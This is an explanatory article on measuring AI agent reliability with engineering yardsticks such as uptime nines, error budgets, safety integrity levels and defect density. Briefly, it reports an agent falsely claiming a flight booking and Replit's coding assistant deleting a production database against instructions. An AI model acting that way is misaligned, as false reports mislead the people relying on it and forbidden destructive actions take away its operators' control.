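# Reliability targets from engineering as yardsticks for AI agents

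## What a reliability number states

A reliability target is a numerical limit on how often a system may fail. Operators of online services promise uptime of 99.9% or 99.99%. Software teams track defects per thousand lines of code, and manufacturers track defects per million opportunities. Engineers design emergency shutdown systems to meet safety integrity levels, which are bands of permitted failure probability. Airliner designers work to a limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

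Companies now give consequential work to AI agents, programs in which a language model operates other software to change code, manage databases or deal with customers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of over 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI, and draws on aviation, nuclear power and the car industry for better ways to measure reliability. Borrowing those industries' numerical targets goes further, and makes sense only if an agent's failures, and the hours or tasks over which they are counted, correspond to something in the original target.

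### Numerator and denominator

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical engineering, defines reliability in its online vocabulary, Electropedia (*reliability*, 2015), as the "ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions". According to a note in the entry, the interval may be calendar time, operating cycles or distance, whichever suits the item, as long as the unit is clear.

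A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, such as miles driven. Leaving out the exposure can reverse a comparison. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes four companies testing self-driving cars in California that together recorded 479 disengagements (moments when a car left autonomous mode) from December 2017 to November 2019. Ranking the companies by total disengagements gives a different order from ranking them by disengagements per mile.

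The numerator takes more judgement. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, distinguish a fault, an error and a failure. A fault is a cause, such as a bug in a program. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure occurs when users receive incorrect service. Many errors never affect the service, so counting bugs does not give the number of failures.

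Failures also differ in severity. Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist at Bielefeld University, compares two car failures in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (2008). An engine that cuts out on starting is a nuisance, while a wheel that comes off at high speed is dangerous. He explains that a target for dangerous failures covers only the wheel failure.

It can be uncertain whether an agent has succeeded or failed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking test in which the company's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grading rules marked the attempt as failed, though the customer would have been better off. The guide also warns against counting a failure as a success, since an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

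### Tasks, runs and steps

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the surrounding software that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. A *task* is a job with a definite criterion of success. A *run* is one attempt at a task, and a *step* is one action within a run. As *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes, at each step the model receives the record of the run so far and writes a response, which may include a tool call. The environment's reply is then added to the record. One run may contain dozens of steps, so a 1% failure rate per step is very different from a 1% failure rate per run.

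Two runs of the same task can end differently. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable one, which should make the output repeatable.

In practice, a hosted model's output can vary even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to changes in batch size. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes with the load. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computer arithmetic rounds, the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A minute difference can change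 which token the model ranks highest. Some users cannot choose temperature 0 at all. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the setting on Amazon's cloud service.

Tools add variation when they time out or return new data, but an agent's behavior can vary even when its tools behave consistently. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment that rules out tools as a cause by using ten simulated ones that always return the same output for the same input.

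Small differences between runs grow because each step feeds the next. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times over the same 500 tasks and found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, then followed different strategies. One agent, at temperature 0, solved 19.8% of the tasks on its worst pass and 25.2% on its best. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) treats variation as a problem when it affects the process the agent serves. Two differently worded emails may both be fine, but an agent should not approve a refund on Monday and deny the same refund on Tuesday.

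### Success over many steps

Suppose each step fails with probability *p*, and one failed step ruins the run. The probability that a run of *n* steps succeeds is

(1 − p)^n

If each step has a 1% chance of failure, a run of 10 steps succeeds about 90% of the time and a run of 100 steps about 37% of the time. To succeed on 99% of 100-step runs, the agent would need a failure probability near 1 in 10,000 per step.

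The formula holds only if *p* is the same at every step, steps fail independently, and the agent never repairs a mistake. If the agent can repair mistakes, *p* should count only those it leaves unrepaired. Independence is doubtful. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that step errors are positively correlated, since "a confused agent tends to stay confused". Correlation can change the success rate considerably. If nine out of ten 100-step runs are flawless and the tenth has ten failed steps, the average failure rate is still 1% per step, but 90% of the runs succeed instead of the 37% the formula predicts.

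The same formula applies to repeated runs. Researchers write pass^k for the probability that an agent succeeds on all *k* runs of a task. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% success rate succeeds on all three runs with probability 0.75³, or about 42%.

That calculation works for a single task, but not when 75% is an average over tasks of unequal difficulty. If the agent always succeeds on half of them and succeeds half the time on the rest, its average is 75%, but the average probability of three successes in a row is 56%. Bjarnason and colleagues report the same pattern in a coding agent that averaged 63.5% per run. The simple formula predicts a 10% chance of five straight successes, but the measured figure was 49.1%. The tasks were not equally hard, so the runs of any one task may still have been independent.

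### Survival at a constant rate

For a machine that works continuously, engineers usually count failures per hour. If the rate is a constant λ (lambda), the probability of surviving *t* hours without failure is

R(t) = e^(−λt)

With a constant failure rate of λ = 0.01 per hour, the machine survives 10 hours with probability 90% and 100 hours with probability 37%. The mean time to failure is 1/λ, here 100 hours. Nearly two in three such machines fail before then, though people easily misread the mean as a guarantee of 100 failure-free hours.

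This is the step formula in another form. Butler and Finelli derive it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a program that handles *K* inputs an hour and fails on each with a small probability *p*. After *t* hours the program has handled *Kt* inputs, so its chance of having had no failures is (1 − p)^(Kt). For small *p* this is almost exactly e^(−Kpt), so the hourly failure rate is *K* times *p*.

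If the failure rate is constant, a machine that has run for a thousand hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. *Exponential*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, recommends this model for the long middle part of a product's life, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in. An agent does not wear out, but its record of past steps grows as it works, and mistakes in that record can affect later steps, so its failure rate in the fifth hour of a task may differ from its rate in the first. Butler and Finelli note that a changing rate is harder to estimate, because testers have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission.

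### From tasks to hours

Agent developers mostly report failures per task, whereas several engineering targets are per hour. If an agent fails with probability *q* on a task lasting *T* hours, the equivalent constant rate is

λ = −ln(1 − q) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 5% failure probability on a two-hour task gives 0.026 failures per hour. For small *q* the answer is close to *q* divided by *T*. For large *q* it is not: a 50% failure probability over one hour corresponds to a rate of 0.69 per hour, because a process that runs at that rate would sometimes fail more than once.

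The conversion keeps the assumption of a constant rate, and its result depends on whether the hours counted are the human's or the agent's. Suppose the two-hour task takes a human expert two hours and the agent six minutes. The failure rate is 0.026 per hour of human-equivalent work and 0.51 per hour of the agent's own running time, which is twenty times higher for the same failures. Both figures are correct, so anyone comparing one of them with a target per flight hour has to say which it is.

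Restating a failure limit in units smaller than hours can make the number extremely small. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, give the example of a flight computer that processes ten inputs a second and has an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. It handles 360,000 inputs in that time, so the allowed failure probability per input is only 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. They class anything above one failure in 1,000 hours as low reliability and reserve "ultrareliability" for rates below one failure in ten million hours.

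### Random and systematic failure

The formulas work best for parts that break. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes the definitions of two kinds of failure from IEC 61508, the IEC's general standard for electronic safety systems. A random hardware failure results from degradation of the hardware and occurs at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a cause, such as a mistake in the specification or the software, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process or operating procedures will remove it.

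Nobody can tell when a particular valve will stick, but a manufacturer with thousands of identical valves can predict quite accurately how many will stick in a year. According to the IEC's notes to the definitions, systematic failures cannot be predicted as accurately, because the events that lead to them are hard to foresee.

Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. It can still have a failure rate, because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable mix. A bug that one request in 10,000 triggers gives a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If new customers trigger it once in every 100 requests, the rate rises a hundredfold without any change to the code. A failure rate for software therefore holds only for a particular operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions in real use.

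Agents fit awkwardly into the division between random and systematic failures. A statistician would call an agent's variation from run to run random, because the software samples tokens at random. But in IEC 61508, "random" means only, in Ladkin's words, "that your kit breaks", and every other failure of a safety system counts as systematic. An agent that picks the wrong tool in one run out of twenty has not broken, so the standard counts its failure as systematic, even though the same task may well succeed on another run.

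### Reliability, availability and safety

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, availability as readiness for correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A system can do well on one and badly on another.

Availability depends on repair as well as on failure. Electropedia's *availability* divides time into an up state and a down state, and quick repair shortens the down state. A service that fails once an hour on average and recovers in one second is up 99.97% of the time, but it has only about one chance in 3,000 of getting through an eight-hour shift without interruption. A service that fails once a year and stays down for three and a half days is up only 99% of the time, but it will almost certainly get through the shift. The second service may be better for an agent on a long task if each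 brief interruption forces the agent to start again.

Safety means avoiding harm, so an agent that refuses every task is perfectly safe but has a reliability of zero. An agent may also complete 95% of its tasks and do serious damage in a few of the rest. If one in fifty of its failures destroys data, that happens once per 1,000 tasks, or ten times a day for a company that runs 10,000 tasks daily. Rabanser and colleagues mention a real case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare catastrophes among many harmless runs.

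### Five yardsticks

The engineering targets differ in both halves of the fraction.

| Yardstick | What it counts | Per what | Typical values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime "nines" | Time down, or failed requests | Total time, or total requests | 99.9% to 99.999% up |
| Defect density | Known defects | Thousand lines of code | From below 1 to a few tens |
| Six Sigma | Defects | Million opportunities for a defect | 3.4 |
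| Safety integrity levels (SIL) | Dangerous failures of a safety function | Demand on the function, or hour | From 10⁻²–10⁻¹ per demand (SIL 1) to 10⁻⁵–10⁻⁴ (SIL 4); from 10⁻⁶–10⁻⁵ per hour (SIL 1) to 10⁻⁹–10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) |
| Aviation target | Catastrophic failures | Flight hour | 10⁻⁹ |

The formulas above convert between hours, demands and tasks if the duration or number of steps is known. They don't work for lines of code, because a program's length doesn't show how often it is used, and a bug in a line that never runs causes no failure. They also can't convert one kind of failure into another. The strictest safety integrity level and the aviation target both reach 10⁻⁹ per hour, but an emergency shutdown system can fail dangerously without hurting anyone if nobody needs it that day, while a catastrophic failure in flight normally means the loss of the aircraft.

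## Uptime nines and error budgets

Operators of online services usually state availability in "nines". A service with three nines is up 99.9% of the time, and one with five nines is up 99.999% of the time. Each additional nine cuts the permitted downtime by a factor of ten.

| Availability | Downtime in 30 days | Downtime in a year | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 3.7 days | 10,000 |
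| 99.5% | 3.6 hours | 1.8 days | 5,000 |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 8.8 hours | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 52.6 minutes | 100 |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds | 5.3 minutes | 10 |

The last column suits services that are almost never completely down. Google runs its services from many places at once, so some users nearly always get through. It therefore defines availability as the share of requests that succeed, according to *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its book on running large services. A service with 2.5 million requests a day and a 99.99% target can fail up to 250 of them a day and still meet its target. The same method works for a system that processes records in batches and sits idle in between, so it can also work for an agent that handles separate tasks.

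### Indicators, objectives and agreements

A service level indicator (SLI) measures how well a service is doing. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends dividing the number of good events by the number of all events, for example successful requests by total requests. A service level objective (SLO) is the target for that indicator over a stated period, such as 99.9% over four weeks. A service level agreement (SLA) is a contract that gives customers a refund or other remedy if the service misses the target. Google's *Service Level Objectives* suggests telling an SLO from an SLA by asking what happens after a miss. If there is no explicit consequence, the target is almost certainly an SLO.

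Companies often use all three together. For its office software, Google might promise customers 99.9% uptime each quarter, back the promise with a contract that includes penalties, and hold its own engineers to a stricter internal target.

The same indicator can give different results depending on where engineers measure it. A server's log doesn't record requests that never reached the server, so figures from the log look better than figures from users' browsers.

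### Why 100% is the wrong target

Google's engineers argue that a service should be reliable enough for its users and no more. A request passes through a phone, a wireless network and an internet provider before it reaches the service, and Google measured typical error rates of 0.01% to 1% for internet providers alone. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell whether a service is 99.99% or 99.999% reliable.

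Each improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before. In Google's example, a service earns $1 million, and raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% prevents 0.09% of requests from failing. Those requests are worth $900, so the improvement is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

Requiring perfect reliability would also prevent a team from updating its service, because any update could cause an outage. Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, such as new releases. When Google acquired YouTube in 2006, it set a lower availability target for the site than for its business products, because YouTube was growing fast and needed new features more.

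The argument about users' phones and connections is weaker for agents. When a page fails to load, the user can't tell whether the phone or the server is at fault, and just reloads it. But a refund to the wrong customer doesn't look like a connection problem. The arguments from cost and change still apply.

### How an error budget works

An error budget is 100% minus the objective. If the objective is 99.9% and a service receives 3 million requests in four weeks, its budget is 3,000 failed requests. An outage that causes 1,500 failures uses up half of it.

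The team first chooses an objective and a period. Google Cloud (2018) recommends a rolling period, such as the most recent four weeks, over a calendar period. With a calendar month, an outage on the 30th has almost no consequences because the budget resets within two days.

The team then tracks how fast the service is using its budget. The burn rate is the current failure rate divided by the permitted one. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly to the end of the period. For a 99.9% objective over 30 days, a failure rate of 1% means a burn rate of 10 and uses up the budget in three days. A total outage means a burn rate of 1,000 and uses it up in 43 minutes.

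Burn rates help to decide when to wake an engineer. An alert that goes off whenever the failure rate exceeds 0.1% for ten minutes could do so 144 times a day on a service that still meets its objective. As a starting point, Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends paging someone when the service uses 2% of a 30-day budget in one hour or 5% in six hours. A slower leak of 10% in three days leads to a ticket for the next working day. The corresponding burn rate is

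burn rate = share of budget used × length of period / length of alert window

Thirty days have 720 hours, so the one-hour alert goes off at a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 / 1 = 14.4, and the six-hour alert goes off at 0.05 × 720 / 6 = 6.

These settings fail at extreme targets. At 99.999%, a total outage uses up the month's error budget in 26 seconds, before anyone can respond. The only defense is to make a total outage very unlikely, for example by releasing each change to 1% of users first. At 90%, even a total outage has a burn rate of only 10, so the one-hour alert can never go off. A team whose agent succeeds on about 90% of its tasks would need different settings.

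Finally, the team agrees in advance what happens when the budget runs out. Under Thurgood's policy, the team stops all releases except urgent fixes and security patches until the service is back within its objective. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must also analyze the incident in writing and fix its root cause. GitLab, which hosts software projects, sets a milder rule in *Engineering Error Budgets*. Its objective is 99.95%, which allows about 20 minutes of failure in 28 days. Teams that exceed their budget must put reliability ahead of new features, but they can apply for a temporary exception.

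Google Cloud warns that if developers keep writing new code during a release freeze, the changes pile up and the releases that follow are likely to break. Alex Hidalgo, a former Google engineer who now works for a company that sells SLO software, says in Google's podcast episode *The One With SLOs* that Google's books overemphasize the rule that teams that have used up their error budget should stop shipping features. The rule worked for most teams at Google, but some teams elsewhere do not own the code they depend on, so they cannot stop its releases. He would use the budget mainly to inform decisions.

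Most companies that run agents are in the position Hidalgo describes, because another company trains and hosts the model.

### The uptime of model providers

An agent cannot work while its model is unreachable, so the provider's availability limits the agent's. Providers promise between two and three nines:

- OpenAI offers a 99.9% uptime SLA for all the models listed in OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Fast mode costs more than the standard service.
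- Amazon's cloud division gives customers credits when the monthly uptime of Bedrock, its service for hosted models, falls below 99.9%, under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023). For customers who reserve capacity, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) gives a target of 99.5%.
- Google promises 99.5% a month for its Gemini models in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)*.
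- Anthropic handles standard requests with "best-effort availability", according to Anthropic's *Service tiers*. Its Priority Tier has a 99.5% target, but the company no longer sells it.

The contracts define uptime generously. Under Google's contract, downtime begins only when more than 5% of requests fail for at least five minutes in a row. A service that failed a steady 4% of requests all month would have 100% uptime.

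AWS averages availability over all five-minute intervals in the month and counts intervals with no requests from the customer as fully available. Suppose an agent runs for one hour every night and Bedrock is down for 40 minutes of one of those hours. The agent loses 2.2% of its working time that month, but Bedrock's measured uptime is 99.91%, so the customer gets no credit.

Providers also publish the uptime they have achieved. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reported about 99.05% for Anthropic's API over the 90 days to late April. The institute, which studies digital infrastructure, called this substandard for business services. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17% on its status page on June 10 and 99.46% on August 26. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% for its APIs from December 2025 to March 2026.

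| Service | Period | Published uptime | Equivalent downtime in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | 90 days to late April 2026 | 99.05% | 20.5 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to June 10, 2026 | 99.17% | 17.9 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to August 26, 2026 | 99.46% | 11.7 hours |
| Claude Code (coding agent) | 90 days to August 26, 2026 | 99.38% | 13.4 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 13 minutes |
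| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 1.9 hours |

The two companies' figures are hard to compare. OpenAI averages its numbers over all customer tiers, models and types of error, and notes that individual customers' results may differ. Its figures also cover an earlier period. In July 2026 OpenAI had four incidents in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026).

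Tools lower the limit further. If an agent needs a model with 99.46% availability and three tools with 99.9% each, and they fail independently, all four are up 99.2% of the time. A single long outage can cause more downtime in a month than the remaining 0.8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that a Microsoft outage had caused errors in Claude's email, calendar and search tools for Microsoft 365 for almost 25 hours, or 3.4% of a month.

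A company can raise the limit on an agent's availability by switching to a second provider during an outage, but the agent may make more mistakes if the second model is worse at the same tasks.

### Successful responses and successful tasks

These uptime figures all measure whether a response came back. A web server attaches a status code to each response, and codes from 500 to 599 mean the server failed. Google's worked example of an SLO counts every other response as a success. AWS counts only requests that return a 500 error as failures. If an agent refunds the wrong customer, every request involved may still return a normal code.

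Task success, meaning that the agent did the work correctly, can differ widely from service success. OpenAI's status page showed 100% uptime for its coding agent, Codex, from December 2025 to March 2026. That figure shows that developers could reach Codex, but it doesn't measure whether its code worked.

At SREcon, a site reliability conference, engineers at Bloomberg, the financial data company, described in October 2025 how they set objectives for language models. *Dashboards & Dragons* (Griffith and Furino, 2025) gives examples of objectives for the service. One requires more than 99.9% of requests to a model to return something other than a 5XX code. Another requires the first token to arrive within 500 milliseconds for 99.9% of requests, measured over a rolling day.

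Griffith and Furino listed the correctness of a model's output as a separate issue. For agents, they recommended tracing each step of a run, using one language model to judge another's work, and adding guardrails and a second layer of checks. They set no numerical objective for any of these in their slides. Bloomberg's example therefore keeps the familiar method for service success, but its methods for correctness are still tools for investigation.

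Engineers cannot subtract failures from an error budget if their monitoring misses them, which makes it hard for the budget to cover correctness. Ordinary software has the same problem, and Google describes two ways around it. Engineers can feed the system inputs whose correct outputs they already know, or they can check a sample of real outputs with an independent method that usually takes more resources.

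For an agent, the first method means mixing test tasks into its daily work. This gives clear results, but Google cautions that artificial traffic covers only a small part of what users do. Successful tests can hide a fault that affects only real users. The second method, grading a sample of real tasks, avoids that problem, but its accuracy depends on the size of the sample and the quality of the grader.

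### A budget for 1,000 tasks a day

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 customer requests a day and its owner sets an objective of 99% correct. Over 30 days it handles 30,000 requests, so the error budget is 300 failures. If it fails on 5% of requests, its burn rate is 5 and the budget lasts six days.

If the owner knew the result of every task, Google's alerts would work well. Two percent of the budget is six failures, so six failures in one hour would page an engineer. At a failure rate of 1%, an average hour has 0.4 failures, so six in an hour would almost never happen by chance.

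Now suppose people grade a random 2% of the tasks, or 20 a day. They grade 600 tasks a month, and each failure they find represents 50, a sixth of the budget. If an agent fails on exactly 1% of tasks, the sample will contain six failures on average, but by chance the count will usually fall anywhere between 2 and 11. The estimated total for the month could therefore be anywhere from 100 to 550 when the true number is 300. In 39% of months the sample would contain seven or more failures, and the agent would appear to be over budget.

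The sample contains less than one task per hour, which is too few for hourly alerts. Google describes a similar problem with ordinary services that get little traffic. At ten requests an hour and a 99.9% objective, a single failure uses 13.9% of the monthly budget. One remedy it suggests is to pool several related services. The owner of several similar agents could pool their graded tasks in the same way, though a serious fault in one agent might then not show in the average.

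Automatic grading can cover every task, but the grader makes mistakes. Suppose it is wrong 3% of the time, for good and bad work alike. It will pass 9 of the 300 real failures and reject 891 of the 29,700 correct results. The owner will see 1,182 reported failures, almost four times the budget, and about three quarters of them will be false alarms. With this grader, a perfect agent would appear to fail 900 of the 30,000 tasks.

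If the owner knows the grader's error rate *e*, it is possible to correct the observed failure rate *f*:

true failure rate = (f − e) / (1 − 2e)

Here *f* is 3.94% and *e* is 3%, which gives the correct failure rate of 1%. But the result is sensitive to small errors in *e*. If the grader's error rate were actually 2.5%, the same observations would mean a true failure rate of 1.5%, or about 455 failures.

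A better solution is for people to check every result the grader rejects. That means about 39 checks a day instead of 1,000, and it removes the false alarms. The final count would be 291, close to the true 300. This works only if the grader actually catches 97% of failures. If the grader and the agent make the same error about the refund policy, the grader will pass the agent's mistakes and nobody will review them. People should also check a few of the results it accepts.

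Thurgood's policy already accounts for measurement errors. The team must work on reliability if miscategorized errors hid a missed objective, but may continue working on new features if such errors used up budget without affecting any users.

### Severe failures

A plain count treats all failures alike. Suppose a mild failure is a clumsy reply that a customer has to ask about, and a severe one exposes another customer's account details and does as much harm as 300 mild ones. In a month, Agent A has 290 mild failures, and Agent B has 100 mild failures and two severe ones. By count, both are within the budget of 300, and B looks much better with 102 failures. Weighted by harm, A has used 290 units of the budget and B has used 700.

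Weighting the failures is one remedy, but it lets a team trade one kind for another. An agent with no mild failures could expose one customer's details every month and stay within budget. A separate budget for each kind of failure prevents this. The owner might allow 300 mild failures a month, ten that leave damage a person has to repair, and none that expose account details.

Google makes a similar distinction for a contacts app. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers should fix the problem quickly while the app keeps running. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, they should be prepared to take the whole service down, even though that increases downtime. For agents, zero tolerance means that a single case is enough to suspend the agent or take away the tool involved, not that the probability of a case is zero.

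Sampling will usually miss such cases. If two severe failures occur among 30,000 tasks, a 2% sample misses both 96% of the time. The owner has to watch every run for particular actions, such as deleting records or sending data outside the company. Ordinary software can do this reliably when the forbidden action is easy to recognize in the log of tool calls. Detection is much harder when the action is normally allowed and only the circumstances make it wrong, as with a payment to the wrong supplier.

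### What to do when an agent's budget runs out

A release freeze makes sense for web services because changes cause most of their outages. But an agent may fail on 2% of its tasks month after month with the same model, instructions and tools. Freezing releases will not lower that rate, and may delay a new model or better instructions that would.

A freeze is still useful if failures rose after a change that the owner controls, though going back to the previous version may be enough. If the failure rate is steady, the owner needs another response, such as having a person approve more of the agent's work or withdrawing the types of task on which it fails most often. Google's advice for low-traffic services similarly includes redesigning the product so that each failure does less harm.

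Uptime nines apply directly to agents as a measure of availability. On current provider figures, an agent that relies on a single model provider should expect two or three nines. Error budgets also work for correctness, provided that failures are frequent enough to count and mild enough to add together. The grader that checks for failures must also have an error rate well below the permitted failure rate, or people must review its rejections. The usual 99.9% target does not carry over to correctness because it suits failed requests that a user can easily repeat. An agent's owner has to set a new target based on how much harm its mistakes do.

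## Software defect densities

Software teams use error budgets to count failures in use and defect density to measure flaws in the code itself. Defect density is the number of known defects divided by the size of the software, usually measured in thousands of lines of code (KLOC). A program of 50,000 lines with 40 known defects has a density of 0.8 per KLOC.

Defect density depends heavily on the counting rules, so using it to compare coding agents with programmers is harder than it looks, even though both write code.

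### What goes into the count

Teams count lines of code in different ways. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) quotes two very low defect densities. Les Hatton, who devised rules for safer C programming, achieved about 0.24 defects per thousand executable lines. Praxis, a critical-software company, achieved 0.22 per thousand lines on a system that helps helicopters land on ships. Praxis included comments and annotations in its line count, and Hatton did not. If 40% of Praxis's lines were comments, its density would be 0.37 by Hatton's method.

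Teams also have to decide what a defect is. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected 787,562 functions (short, self-contained blocks of a program) from open-source projects and had AI models write the same functions from their descriptions. They checked the Python functions with Pylint, a static-analysis tool that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. Nearly half of its warnings about human code were for using parts of a component that its author had marked as internal, which programmers often do on purpose.

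Dividing the number of warnings by the number of lines gives these approximate densities:

| Author of the Python code | Warnings per KLOC, all rules | Warnings per KLOC without that rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | 118 | 62 |
| OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95 | 92 |

The human code looks worse when the rule is included, but excluding it reverses the comparison. All four densities are hundreds of times higher than Hatton's and Praxis's because static analysis also flags issues such as unused parameters, which rarely cause a failure.

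Defect density also depends on when the defects are counted. A density for delivered software excludes defects that reviewers and testers removed before release. After release, the team can count only the defects that someone has found.

### Where the benchmarks come from

Ladkin puts good practice at less than one defect per thousand lines of code in delivered software. He and three other specialists agreed on this in a 2004 discussion, so the figure is expert opinion, not a survey result. He took Hatton's figure from a personal communication and conference slides. The Praxis figures come from slides by Peter Amey of Praxis, who was one of the four specialists.

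Praxis's densities are calculated from only a few defects. The helicopter system had 27,000 lines, so 0.22 defects per KLOC means six defects. A later project, for the Mondex smart card, had 100,000 lines and 0.04 defects per KLOC, or four defects. If these counts vary by chance as counts of rare events usually do, the underlying density of the Mondex software could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.10.

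Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* gives an industry average of 1 to 25 errors per 1,000 lines of code in delivered software. This range is only a rough guide, because it is wide and the studies behind it go back to 1981.

Coverity, a company that sold static-analysis software, scanned open-source and commercial code in 2013 and reported 0.59 defects per thousand lines of open-source code and 0.72 per thousand lines of commercial code. Using one tool for both makes the comparison fairer than most, but the tool detects only certain kinds of flaw and cannot check whether a program does what its users need.

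The most famous figure is for the Space Shuttle's flight software. In 1996 the magazine *Fast Company* reported that the last three versions, each 420,000 lines long, had one error each. That is about 0.002 errors per KLOC, far below the other benchmarks. The figure counts only errors that had been found, in software that flew fewer than ten missions a year.

### Why density does not give a failure rate

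Software defects differ widely in how often they cause failures, from every week to almost never. Edward Adams of IBM measured this difference in a 1984 study of design errors that customers had reported between 1975 and 1980. He sorted the faults into eight classes by the average time a fault takes to cause a failure. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reprints his estimates for nine products.

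The table gives the estimates for the first product. The last column follows from the other two, because each class contributes failures in proportion to its share of the faults divided by its average time.

| Average time for one fault to appear | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
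| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

About 2% of the faults account for two-thirds of the failures, while a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of use. With 10,000 machines running the software, a 5,000-year fault would still appear on one of them about every six months.

Fixing every fault in the first six rows would cut the defect density by 98% but the failure rate by only 34%. Fixing the faults in the last two rows instead would hardly change the density but would cut the failure rate by 66%.

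Debugging tends to remove the faults that cause failures most often first, so later fixes achieve less. In Littlewood's figures for a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after the 40th failure in testing and 1,054 seconds after the 130th, so 90 further repairs had made the system less than four times as reliable.

By the figures in the table, the rarest third of Adams's faults causes less than 1% of failures. Ladkin cites this third and concludes that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures, which appears to confuse a share of the faults with a share of the failures.

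Adams's data also show how much the density depends on when counting stops. Suppose a program has the mix of faults in the table and one fault per KLOC in total. After 1,000 months of combined use by all its customers, about 17% of the faults will have appeared, and the known density will be 0.17. After 100,000 months it will be 0.93, more than five times as high, only because people have used the program more.

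Two programs of 10,000 lines with ten defects each have the same density, 1 per KLOC, but can fail at very different rates. If all ten defects in program A belong to the rarest class, together they cause a failure once in 500 years. If program B has nine such defects and one from the most frequent class, it fails about every 19 months, over 300 times as often as A. But for a customer who never uses the feature with the frequent defect, B is about as reliable as A.

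### Defects in code written by AI

Most large comparisons of human and AI code rely on static analysis. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) examined over 500,000 samples of Python and Java and found more high-risk security weaknesses in the AI code. The same researchers later added C, where the results were less clear. The table gives the share of functions in their 2026 study with at least one security warning.

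| Language | People | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The kinds of weakness also differed. In Python, code from OpenAI's model had about 13,400 warnings for command injection, which can let an attacker run commands on the computer, compared with 2,200 in the human code. The human code had about 13,200 warnings for failing to check for unusual conditions, compared with 1,500 in the model's code. In C, the human code had more of the severe memory errors.

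The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones. Improta and colleagues think this is because the models left out code for handling errors and unusual cases. The difference in length can reverse a ranking. In C, OpenAI's model had fewer security warnings than people per thousand functions (172 against 207) but more per thousand lines of code (11.8 against 7.8).

The study mostly used models far weaker than today's, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they wrote each function from a short description without seeing the rest of the project. The study also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and its code triggered defect warnings on about two-thirds of them and security warnings on about a third. The researchers had chosen tasks that tended to produce warnings, so the shares are probably lower in ordinary work.

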